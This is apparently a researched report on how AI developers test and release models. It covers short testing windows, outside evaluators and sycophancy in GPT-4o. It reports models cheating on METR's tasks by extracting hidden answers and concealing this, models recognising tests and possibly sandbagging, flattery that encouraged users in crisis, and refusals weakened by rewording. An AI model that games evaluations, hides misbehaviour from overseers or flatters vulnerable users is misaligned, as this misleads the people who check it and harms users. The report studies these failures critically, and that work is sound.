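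The allegation about Google would supply a motive that the Post's sources did not give. The claim about testing time is less new, because the plaintiffs rely on the preparedness team's admission, already reported by the Post, that its work was "squeezed". The claim also seems too broad. According to OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before release. About 50 experts had tested GPT-4 over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). OpenAI did cut outside testers' time after 2024, but for GPT-4o the week seems to describe only the catastrophic-risk tests.

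A longer round of those tests would probably not have helped the people in these cases. The mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died in July 2025, sued in June 2026. She says her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months and that OpenAI's safety systems never intervened. The count starts in January 2024, so some of those conversations may predate GPT-4o. Testers checking whether the model would help with weapons would not have found this failure. To find it, someone would have had to simulate long, intimate conversations with a person in distress, or watch for such conversations after release.

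GPT-4o also kept changing after its launch. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days of releasing it because it made the model too flattering. A plaintiff whose relative died in 2025 therefore has to show which version caused the harm, and whether anyone could have found the fault in May 2024.

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death in February. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medicine and urged her to keep it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models made the ban on reproducing copyrighted text a firm limit but gave the guidance on medical advice less authority. If the weaker medical guidance was the cause, the fault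 lay in a rule OpenAI had written, and more time for testing would have helped only if the results had led the company to change it.

OpenAI has mostly defended itself by disputing what caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT, sued in August 2025. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports that OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility. The company said he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken terms that forbid using it for suicide or self-harm. The terms may matter in court, but they are a poor answer to questions about safety review, because reviewers should expect some users to break the rules, especially in a crisis. In the Wan case, a spokesperson called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used a model that OpenAI has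 since discontinued. The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after she died.

By June 2026, at least 18 related cases were part of a coordinated proceeding in California. Florida had also become the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the company hid serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to children. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October. The allegations remain unproven. Internal documents could show whether OpenAI planned tests for emotional dependence or suicidal users and dropped them to make the May date. If it did, the release pressure contributed directly to the harm. If nobody had planned such tests, a later launch date would have given OpenAI more time to test for other dangers.

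## Red teams and outside testers: time, access and independence

In 2024, OpenAI's staff had one week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, but its outside red teamers had worked with versions of the model for months. By spring 2025, outside testers were also short of time.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people, a mix of OpenAI employees and outside testers. GPT-4's testers had six months, while the testers of o3, a more capable model that OpenAI was about to release, expected less than a week. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important,"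 one o3 tester said.

Testers found some dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months, according to a person quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

The tests had also become narrower. OpenAI had committed to checking what a model could do after *fine-tuning*, or extra training on specialised data, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon might do the same. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for example, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Some testers also worked on *checkpoints*, versions of a model that its developer saves before finishing it. A former technical employee called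 this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests quicker and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It also said that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete later asked about the article, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework.

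The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and testers have an interest in asking for more time. But METR made a similar complaint publicly. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" with simple tools, and that it expected higher scores with more effort.

### What a week can miss

The two-month figure allows a rough estimate of what a short test would find. If a particular danger takes an average of 60 days of testing to find, and testers are equally likely to find it on any given day, their chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/60).

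| Length of test | Chance of finding the danger |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% |
| 28 days | 37% |
| 180 days | 95% |

The estimate is probably too pessimistic for most dangers. It comes from one person's remark about one model, and GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their tests. Once somebody has worked out how to detect a danger, testers can check the next model for it in hours. The estimate is more realistic for an ability that earlier models lacked, because testers then have to work out what to look for. A developer that releases more capable models more often will face this problem more often and have less time to solve it.

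### What testers reported in 2026

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days with a new model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They also said that researchers often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run a large test. This matters most for rare dangerous behaviour, which a small test or a small trial release can miss.

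Cost limits what testers look for. A customer asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder hacking test out of serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, reduced the scope of its assessment of GPT-6 Astra to fit the five business days OpenAI had agreed to give it. It then got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

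SecureBio helped write AEF-1, so the 20-day figure isn't neutral. SecureBio's published dates are still better evidence than anonymous complaints, and they show that testing time varies a good deal between models.

| OpenAI model | SecureBio's time before release | What it did with the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2–9 April 2026 | Ran its biology tests and had three experts question the model for about 22 hours |
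| GPT-6 Astra | 4 business days | Carried out a reduced assessment |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 October–13 November 2026 | Tested several versions, reported a weakness and tested again |

In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio wrote that it had not systematically tested whether people could get around the model's safeguards. During a week of testing, its experts noticed that rewording a request sometimes weakened a refusal, but they did not have time to learn how far a determined person could exploit this.

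SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards with its full set of risky and harmless biology questions only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of the high-risk questions, compared with more than 90% for the best models, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A limited release is a reasonable time to learn this, as long as the developer acts on the result before widening access.

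More time would not solve every problem. METR tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR (2026) considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. METR needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and an extra month with the same tasks would have given it more examples of cheating instead.

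Time, scope and access multiply, much like the factors in the formula for review as a whole. In an invented example, a model has 100 dangerous faults, and 60 of them are in the areas a tester has agreed to examine. The tester gets a version with its safety filters on, which hide half of those faults and leave 30. In a week the tester finds half of the 30, or 15. A longer test might find 80% of the 30, or 24. In a week with an unfiltered version, the tester would find half of all 60, or 30, so better access would help more than extra time. Neither would reveal any of the 40 faults outside the agreed areas.

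SecureBio asks for model versions without filters or refusal training because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI supplied one for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that version found a way to evade some of the screening that companies use to stop people ordering dangerous DNA, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task, so a tester with access only to that version would not have learned that the model had the ability.

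### Models that recognise a test

A tester can also have plenty of time and still get a misleading answer. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) describes how advanced models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and how some reason about which response would serve them best. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could therefore look harmless throughout its evaluation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people were "losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

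If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, repeating the test produces more clean results but no better information. The extra testing may even do harm if it makes the people approving the release more confident.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI could see the model cheating and trying to hide it, the company would probably also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether such a model was better behaved or just better at hiding its misbehaviour, METR would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which testers don't get in an ordinary evaluation before release.

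Not everyone is so alarmed about current models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that they don't cheat in pursuit of very long-term goals. Such evidence would be less reassuring about a model that was better at recognising tests.

### Testers who depend on the company

No law requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release, NPR reported, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He thought this led to short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

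Testers who depend on AI companies find fewer problems mainly because of the testing conditions they accept. A group that refuses a four-day testing window may get no access at all, and the company can still publish a system card without the group's input. Testers might also soften their conclusions to keep their access, though that is harder to show. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has said that its free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. SecureBio accepts money to cover the cost of some assessments, but never on condition of a particular result, and it doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings from its reports.

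METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on private information. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential material and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. The published post also described a great deal of cheating, which OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed. METR nonetheless told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

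Since September 2026, some evaluators have sought deeper access by working inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught problems that arose much earlier in its development, such as the Hugging Face breach. Apollo arranged to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and whether models undermine that control during internal deployment.

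By early December the two organisations were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the agreement as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. He said that the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so an outsider can't yet say whose account is more accurate. Apollo can make its objections public because its agreement lets it explain the limits of its work.

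Outside testers also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with independent assessors. Even if OpenAI is right about the reason, the firings may have made other employees more cautious. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak.

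### Red teams inside companies

In-house red teamers know more about the system than outsiders, but their careers depend on the company. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked close to it. They recruited participants through professional and social networks, then through introductions from those participants. The group included in-house red teamers, contractors, engineers who did the work alongside another job, and university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience. Two early interviews helped refine the questions, and the later ones averaged 46 minutes. The researchers then grouped the responses by theme.

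Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described it starting just before release. By then a serious finding meant expensive changes and a late product. One participant said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that they should let the "blue team", the people defending the system, win. Another tested a weather prediction system and found a way to pause its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and angry leaders ordered the red team to stop its attacks.

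Ren and colleagues use the term *organisational inertia* for cases where a red team finds little because of how the company has set up the work, even though the system may be unsafe. This can happen when red teamers learn from the developers how they trained the model, and then look for faults where the developers expect them. In another case, a manager told testers to skip attacks already described online, on the assumption that engineers "would have fixed it already". Testers who follow that instruction don't check whether the engineers fixed the flaws.

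Some red teaming was done mostly to show compliance. A domain expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot produce them. At a social media platform, four people divided such a list among themselves and discussed nothing beyond it. This kind of testing can miss any danger that isn't a word on the list. An engineer at an online retailer said that regulators were unlikely to single out one company when violations were common, so her company was content to be the second worst offender.

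Red teamers tended to have less standing than the people whose work they attacked. One government project set six junior red teamers against seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The study can't show how common any of this is. Seventeen people who agreed to an interview aren't a representative sample, and many worked on products such as a clothing app or an online shop, where the danger is much smaller than with the most capable models. Chinese rules on sensitive content may also make word lists more common in China. The interviews do describe how a finding disappears inside a company, which published system cards rarely do.

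The complaints resemble those of people trying to promote ethics in AI companies, whom Ali, Christin and others interviewed for a study published in 2023 and cited by Ren and colleagues. Those people struggled to get attention when a launch was near, to express ethical concerns in numbers, and to keep useful relationships through repeated reorganisations. They also took a personal risk when they raised concerns, and often had to persuade product teams to listen. Red teamers now have a recognised place in the schedule, but in the more recent interviews it often came so late that their findings were just as easy to resist.

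### When a quick test is enough

OpenAI's argument for automation is partly right. In another invented example, a new model has 100 faults, 80 of familiar kinds and 20 of new kinds. Automated tests catch 90% of the familiar faults, 72 in all, in a day. If new faults take 60 days to find on average, a week of testing catches about 2 of them and six months catches 19. The total is 74 faults after a week and 91 after six months, so the shorter test finds most of what the longer one would. But it misses 18 of the 20 new faults, which may well include the most serious ones.

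Most of the red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, because they found the tools inaccurate or unsuited to the job. The tools have probably improved since, and the large AI developers can build better ones than the companies in that study could.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a fairly quick test can lead a developer to change a model. SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version rarely refused to help with evading DNA screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused in the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly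 on 17 November.

SecureBio could work fast because it already had the test and an earlier model to compare with. OpenAI also had time to make the change, which it might not have had if the finding had arrived the day before launch. The danger to the public was limited, since versions with the normal filters refused throughout. The example also weakens OpenAI's earlier defence of testing checkpoints, because versions that SecureBio received within a few weeks of each other behaved very differently on a dangerous task. This change was an improvement, but a late change could also make a model less safe after testers had finished.

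OpenAI also argues that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. It therefore wants testing before release combined with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier one. This approach is sensible for unwanted behaviour that monitors can see and staff can stop, but not for dangerous instructions that a user has already copied.

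A better way to shorten the final test is to start earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when it first outperforms earlier models in training or when the developer later connects it to new tools. Testers who have followed a model for months can spend the last week on what has changed. In-house teams are best placed to follow a model this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems better. But an outside group that first sees the model ten days before launch has little chance to offer the fresh perspective the company wanted from it.

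## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: reviewers against usage figures

Some of OpenAI's reviewers noticed something wrong with a faulty ChatGPT update before it launched in April 2025, but the people who decided to release it gave more weight to figures on how much users liked the model. More testing time would probably not have prevented the launch.

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and heard radio signals through the walls.

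OpenAI published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. The other main account is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on how clearly the reviewers had named the problem.

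### The stages of review

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them into a single model and put that model through review. The review began with offline tests, which don't involve users. Experienced staff then talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally called a "vibe check".

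Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used these tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. Models that might have dangerous new abilities also went through catastrophic-risk tests and red teaming. The last stage was an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users got the new version and staff compared their ratings and habits with those of users on the old one.

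| Stage | What staff looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and faithful to OpenAI's rules | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users | Among the best of the candidates |
| User trials | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and usage | Users liked it and returned more often |

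The table follows OpenAI's order, but in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account, the vibe check came after the user trials. If so, the testers were objecting to a version that had already done better with users, which is harder than raising a doubt before anyone has seen the figures.

No stage of OpenAI's review checked for flattery. The safety tests were unlikely to catch it because it doesn't involve a malicious user. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, already said they should not be sycophantic, as Fortune pointed out at the time. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the review. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

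### A reward for pleasing the user

After a model has learned from a large amount of text, OpenAI trains it further on good example answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

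The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

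honest: 0.8 − 0.3*w*  
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as *w* is below one third. Suppose *w* starts at 0.1 and two separate changes each add 0.15. Either change alone raises *w* to 0.25, which is still below one third, but both together raise it to 0.4. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although neither change looked harmful when tested alone.

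Users' ratings favour flattery partly because people rate answers before they have learned whether the advice was any good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People also can't always tell a wrong answer from a right one. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a convincing answer that confirmed a common misconception over an accurate one.

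OpenAI had been training on users' preferences well before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article whose sources included people who worked on GPT-4o. They said the company had trained the model on millions of choices that users made between two answers. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. Engineers kept training on these choices in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

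The training also undermined the user trial. OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval, then judged the result with a trial that mostly measured users' approval. An update that pleased people more at the expense of honesty would do well in both, which is the kind of shared weakness Sagan warned about.

### The decision to launch

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update and put a handful into user trials. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

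OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. This and the account of a discussion on Slack could both be true if that discussion never became a formal test result. Whether testers named sycophancy matters because an objection that the model flatters people, which OpenAI's rules forbid, is much harder to dismiss than an objection that the model feels off.

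OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test and trial results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The company hasn't named the person who approved the launch, although the Times says that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

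OpenAI acted quickly, but the version it restored, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, had a milder form of the same fault. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved ChatGPT's maths, science and coding. A fallback, like the one OpenAI had ready for GPT-4o's launch in 2024, is much less useful if staff choose it for its abilities without checking whether it shares the new version's fault.

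Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital, three died, and families have sued over some of the cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the chatbot as overly agreeable throughout the spring and summer of 2025, so the few days HH was live can't explain most of the harm.

### Why the usage figures won

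Anyone who wanted to delay the update had to defend an impression from the vibe check against numbers from the user trial. Those numbers also measured something the company badly wanted. Turley had started tracking ChatGPT's usage closely in early 2023, when some colleagues still asked why it would matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back every day or every week had become an important measure of success. That share was also a feedback target, and HH raised it.

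The trial result should not have reassured OpenAI much, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates are badly sycophantic, and that expert testers object to 70 of these and to 180 of the 900 sound ones. An update they object to then has a 70 in 250, or 28%, chance of being sycophantic. Suppose also that, among the updates the testers object to, users like 90% of the sycophantic ones and 80% of the sound ones. Users then like 63 sycophantic updates and 144 sound ones, so a good trial result slightly raises the chance that the update is sycophantic, to 30%.

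If OpenAI had treated the trial as a general quality check that only 40% of sycophantic updates would pass, it would have put the chance that this update was sycophantic at about 16%. Most of the apparent reassurance comes from treating users' approval as a measure of whether the model is good for them.

A longer trial of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because it would have measured users' approval more precisely and made the leaders more confident in the wrong conclusion. Adding expert testers would have helped little, because the existing ones had already noticed that something was wrong. The failure was in *b*, the share of findings the company acts on.

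Longer trials can be useful if they measure more than usage figures. OpenAI said it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which a trial lasting months could have tracked. The public found the fault within two days, probably because people could explain what annoyed them, while the trial mostly recorded clicks and visits.

The software developer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule testers' "vibe checks". He is right about April 2025, but that doesn't mean testers should always be able to block an update because it feels wrong to them. Outsiders don't know how often testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out fine. OpenAI could find out by recording each objection and what happened afterwards, which would also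 give testers figures to set against the test and trial results.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important remedy was to have its review formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a release. The company also promised to act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If OpenAI keeps this promise, an update like HH would fail the review.

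OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its review, improve its offline tests and user trials, and give more weight to spot checks. In some cases it would add an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch. Volunteers may well be keener on ChatGPT than most people, but their comments would be more informative than a thumbs up. OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly minor.

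OpenAI promised that reviewers' bad impressions could block a release, but it hasn't published a rule for how bad they must be, so someone still has to decide. In July 2025, four former US government technologists, writing for Georgetown Law, noted that OpenAI had only summarized its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

### The Code Orange of October 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. Many users complained that it was cold, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The Journal reported that executives had declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring, meaning that staff should treat the problem as urgent. In October they declared another over growth.

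Turley sent the October message to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

The goal gave staff about 11 weeks to raise almost the same figure that had made HH look good, since daily return visits make up much of daily use. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and a spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. This argument is reasonable, since people do return to useful products. But they also return to a chatbot that flatters them, so the company can't tell from the return rate which kind of engagement it has.

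OpenAI also introduced safety tests that month for emotional reliance and for responses to mental health problems. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes them. The company said an update on 3 October had cut the share of replies that broke its mental health guidelines by 65%. A sample of conversations suggested that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million users. By October the company had started to measure the harm, which it hadn't done in April, while also pushing harder for growth.

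In December Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. In his memo he called for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The Journal reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to avoid giving user feedback too much weight, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Executives also overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release that month, but the Journal doesn't say these employees were worried about safety.

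ChatGPT missed another target, one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had found the model's harmful effects hard to contain, though OpenAI's stated reason was falling use. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o each day by then, so OpenAI was giving up far less than it would have in August 2025, when it reversed an earlier decision to retire the model.

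### Whether the remedies held in 2026

Newer models seem to be less sycophantic. OpenAI says GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, and independent researchers found improvements in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These findings don't show that the new launch rule is working, because better training could have produced the same improvement even if OpenAI never blocked a release.

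The improvement is also uneven. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) took conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and had various models write new replies at each point. Every model did better than the chatbot in the original conversation, but harmful replies remained common, and newer or larger models weren't always better. Even GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original conversations, did much better in the test. This is partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen harmful conversations, but the test also lacked ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and its standing instructions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) likewise found large differences between ChatGPT and the same models reached through OpenAI's developer interface, which outside testers normally use.

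OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to learn more about a model before launch without relying on whether users like it. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and grades the results. It forecast that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. The method would probably have been useful in April 2025, but it replaces only one reply, so it can't show how a conversation might drift over weeks of steady encouragement.

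The closest parallel to the April decision came on 6 August 2026, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's main models. It announced the update in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), as it had promised to do for such changes, and published a system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), the same day. The card has results for mental health and emotional reliance but no separate score for sycophancy. OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy but had not promised to publish the results.

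One of the tests uses simulated users who hold long and deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules tripled, from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but still released the model. It said that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, and that it would investigate why the two results disagreed.

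In 2026, as in April 2025, a user trial looked fine, a check without real users gave a warning, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. But in the 2026 trial OpenAI looked for harmful replies, which is much better evidence than whether users came back. How much better depends on the trial's size. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 replies were harmful before the update and 3 in 10,000 afterwards. In a trial with 100,000 replies, OpenAI would find about 30 harmful ones instead of 20, and that difference could easily be due to chance. With a million replies, it would find about 300 instead of 200 and would almost certainly have noticed the increase.

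## Google, xAI and Meta: reports after release and automated reviews

OpenAI published a system card the same day it updated ChatGPT in August 2026, so outsiders could see that results on one self-harm test had got worse. In 2025, Google and xAI each released a leading model without any such document. That year, Meta planned to let software make most of the decisions in its product reviews.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "experimental" release

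Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it published the safety information in pieces over three months.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental" | 0 |
| 16 April | Published a short model card with little about safety tests | 22 |
| 28 April | Added results of tests for dangerous capabilities | 34 |
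| Late June | Published a longer technical report | about 90 |

Google explained that the model had not fully launched. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that Google uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She said the card would come with the production launch and that Google had already run its safety tests. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users to get it "into more people's hands asap".

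Critics said Google had broken its promises. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three, made to the White House in 2023, under a G7 code the same year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish reports on a set timeline, and name its outside testers. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

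Google has a better case on the Seoul pledge than on the White House one. At Seoul it promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, without saying when. The White House pledge covered major public releases, and it is hard to see how a model open to hundreds of millions of people wasn't one. Google's definition also has no time limit. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". If a card is required only at production launch, a model that stays experimental never needs one.

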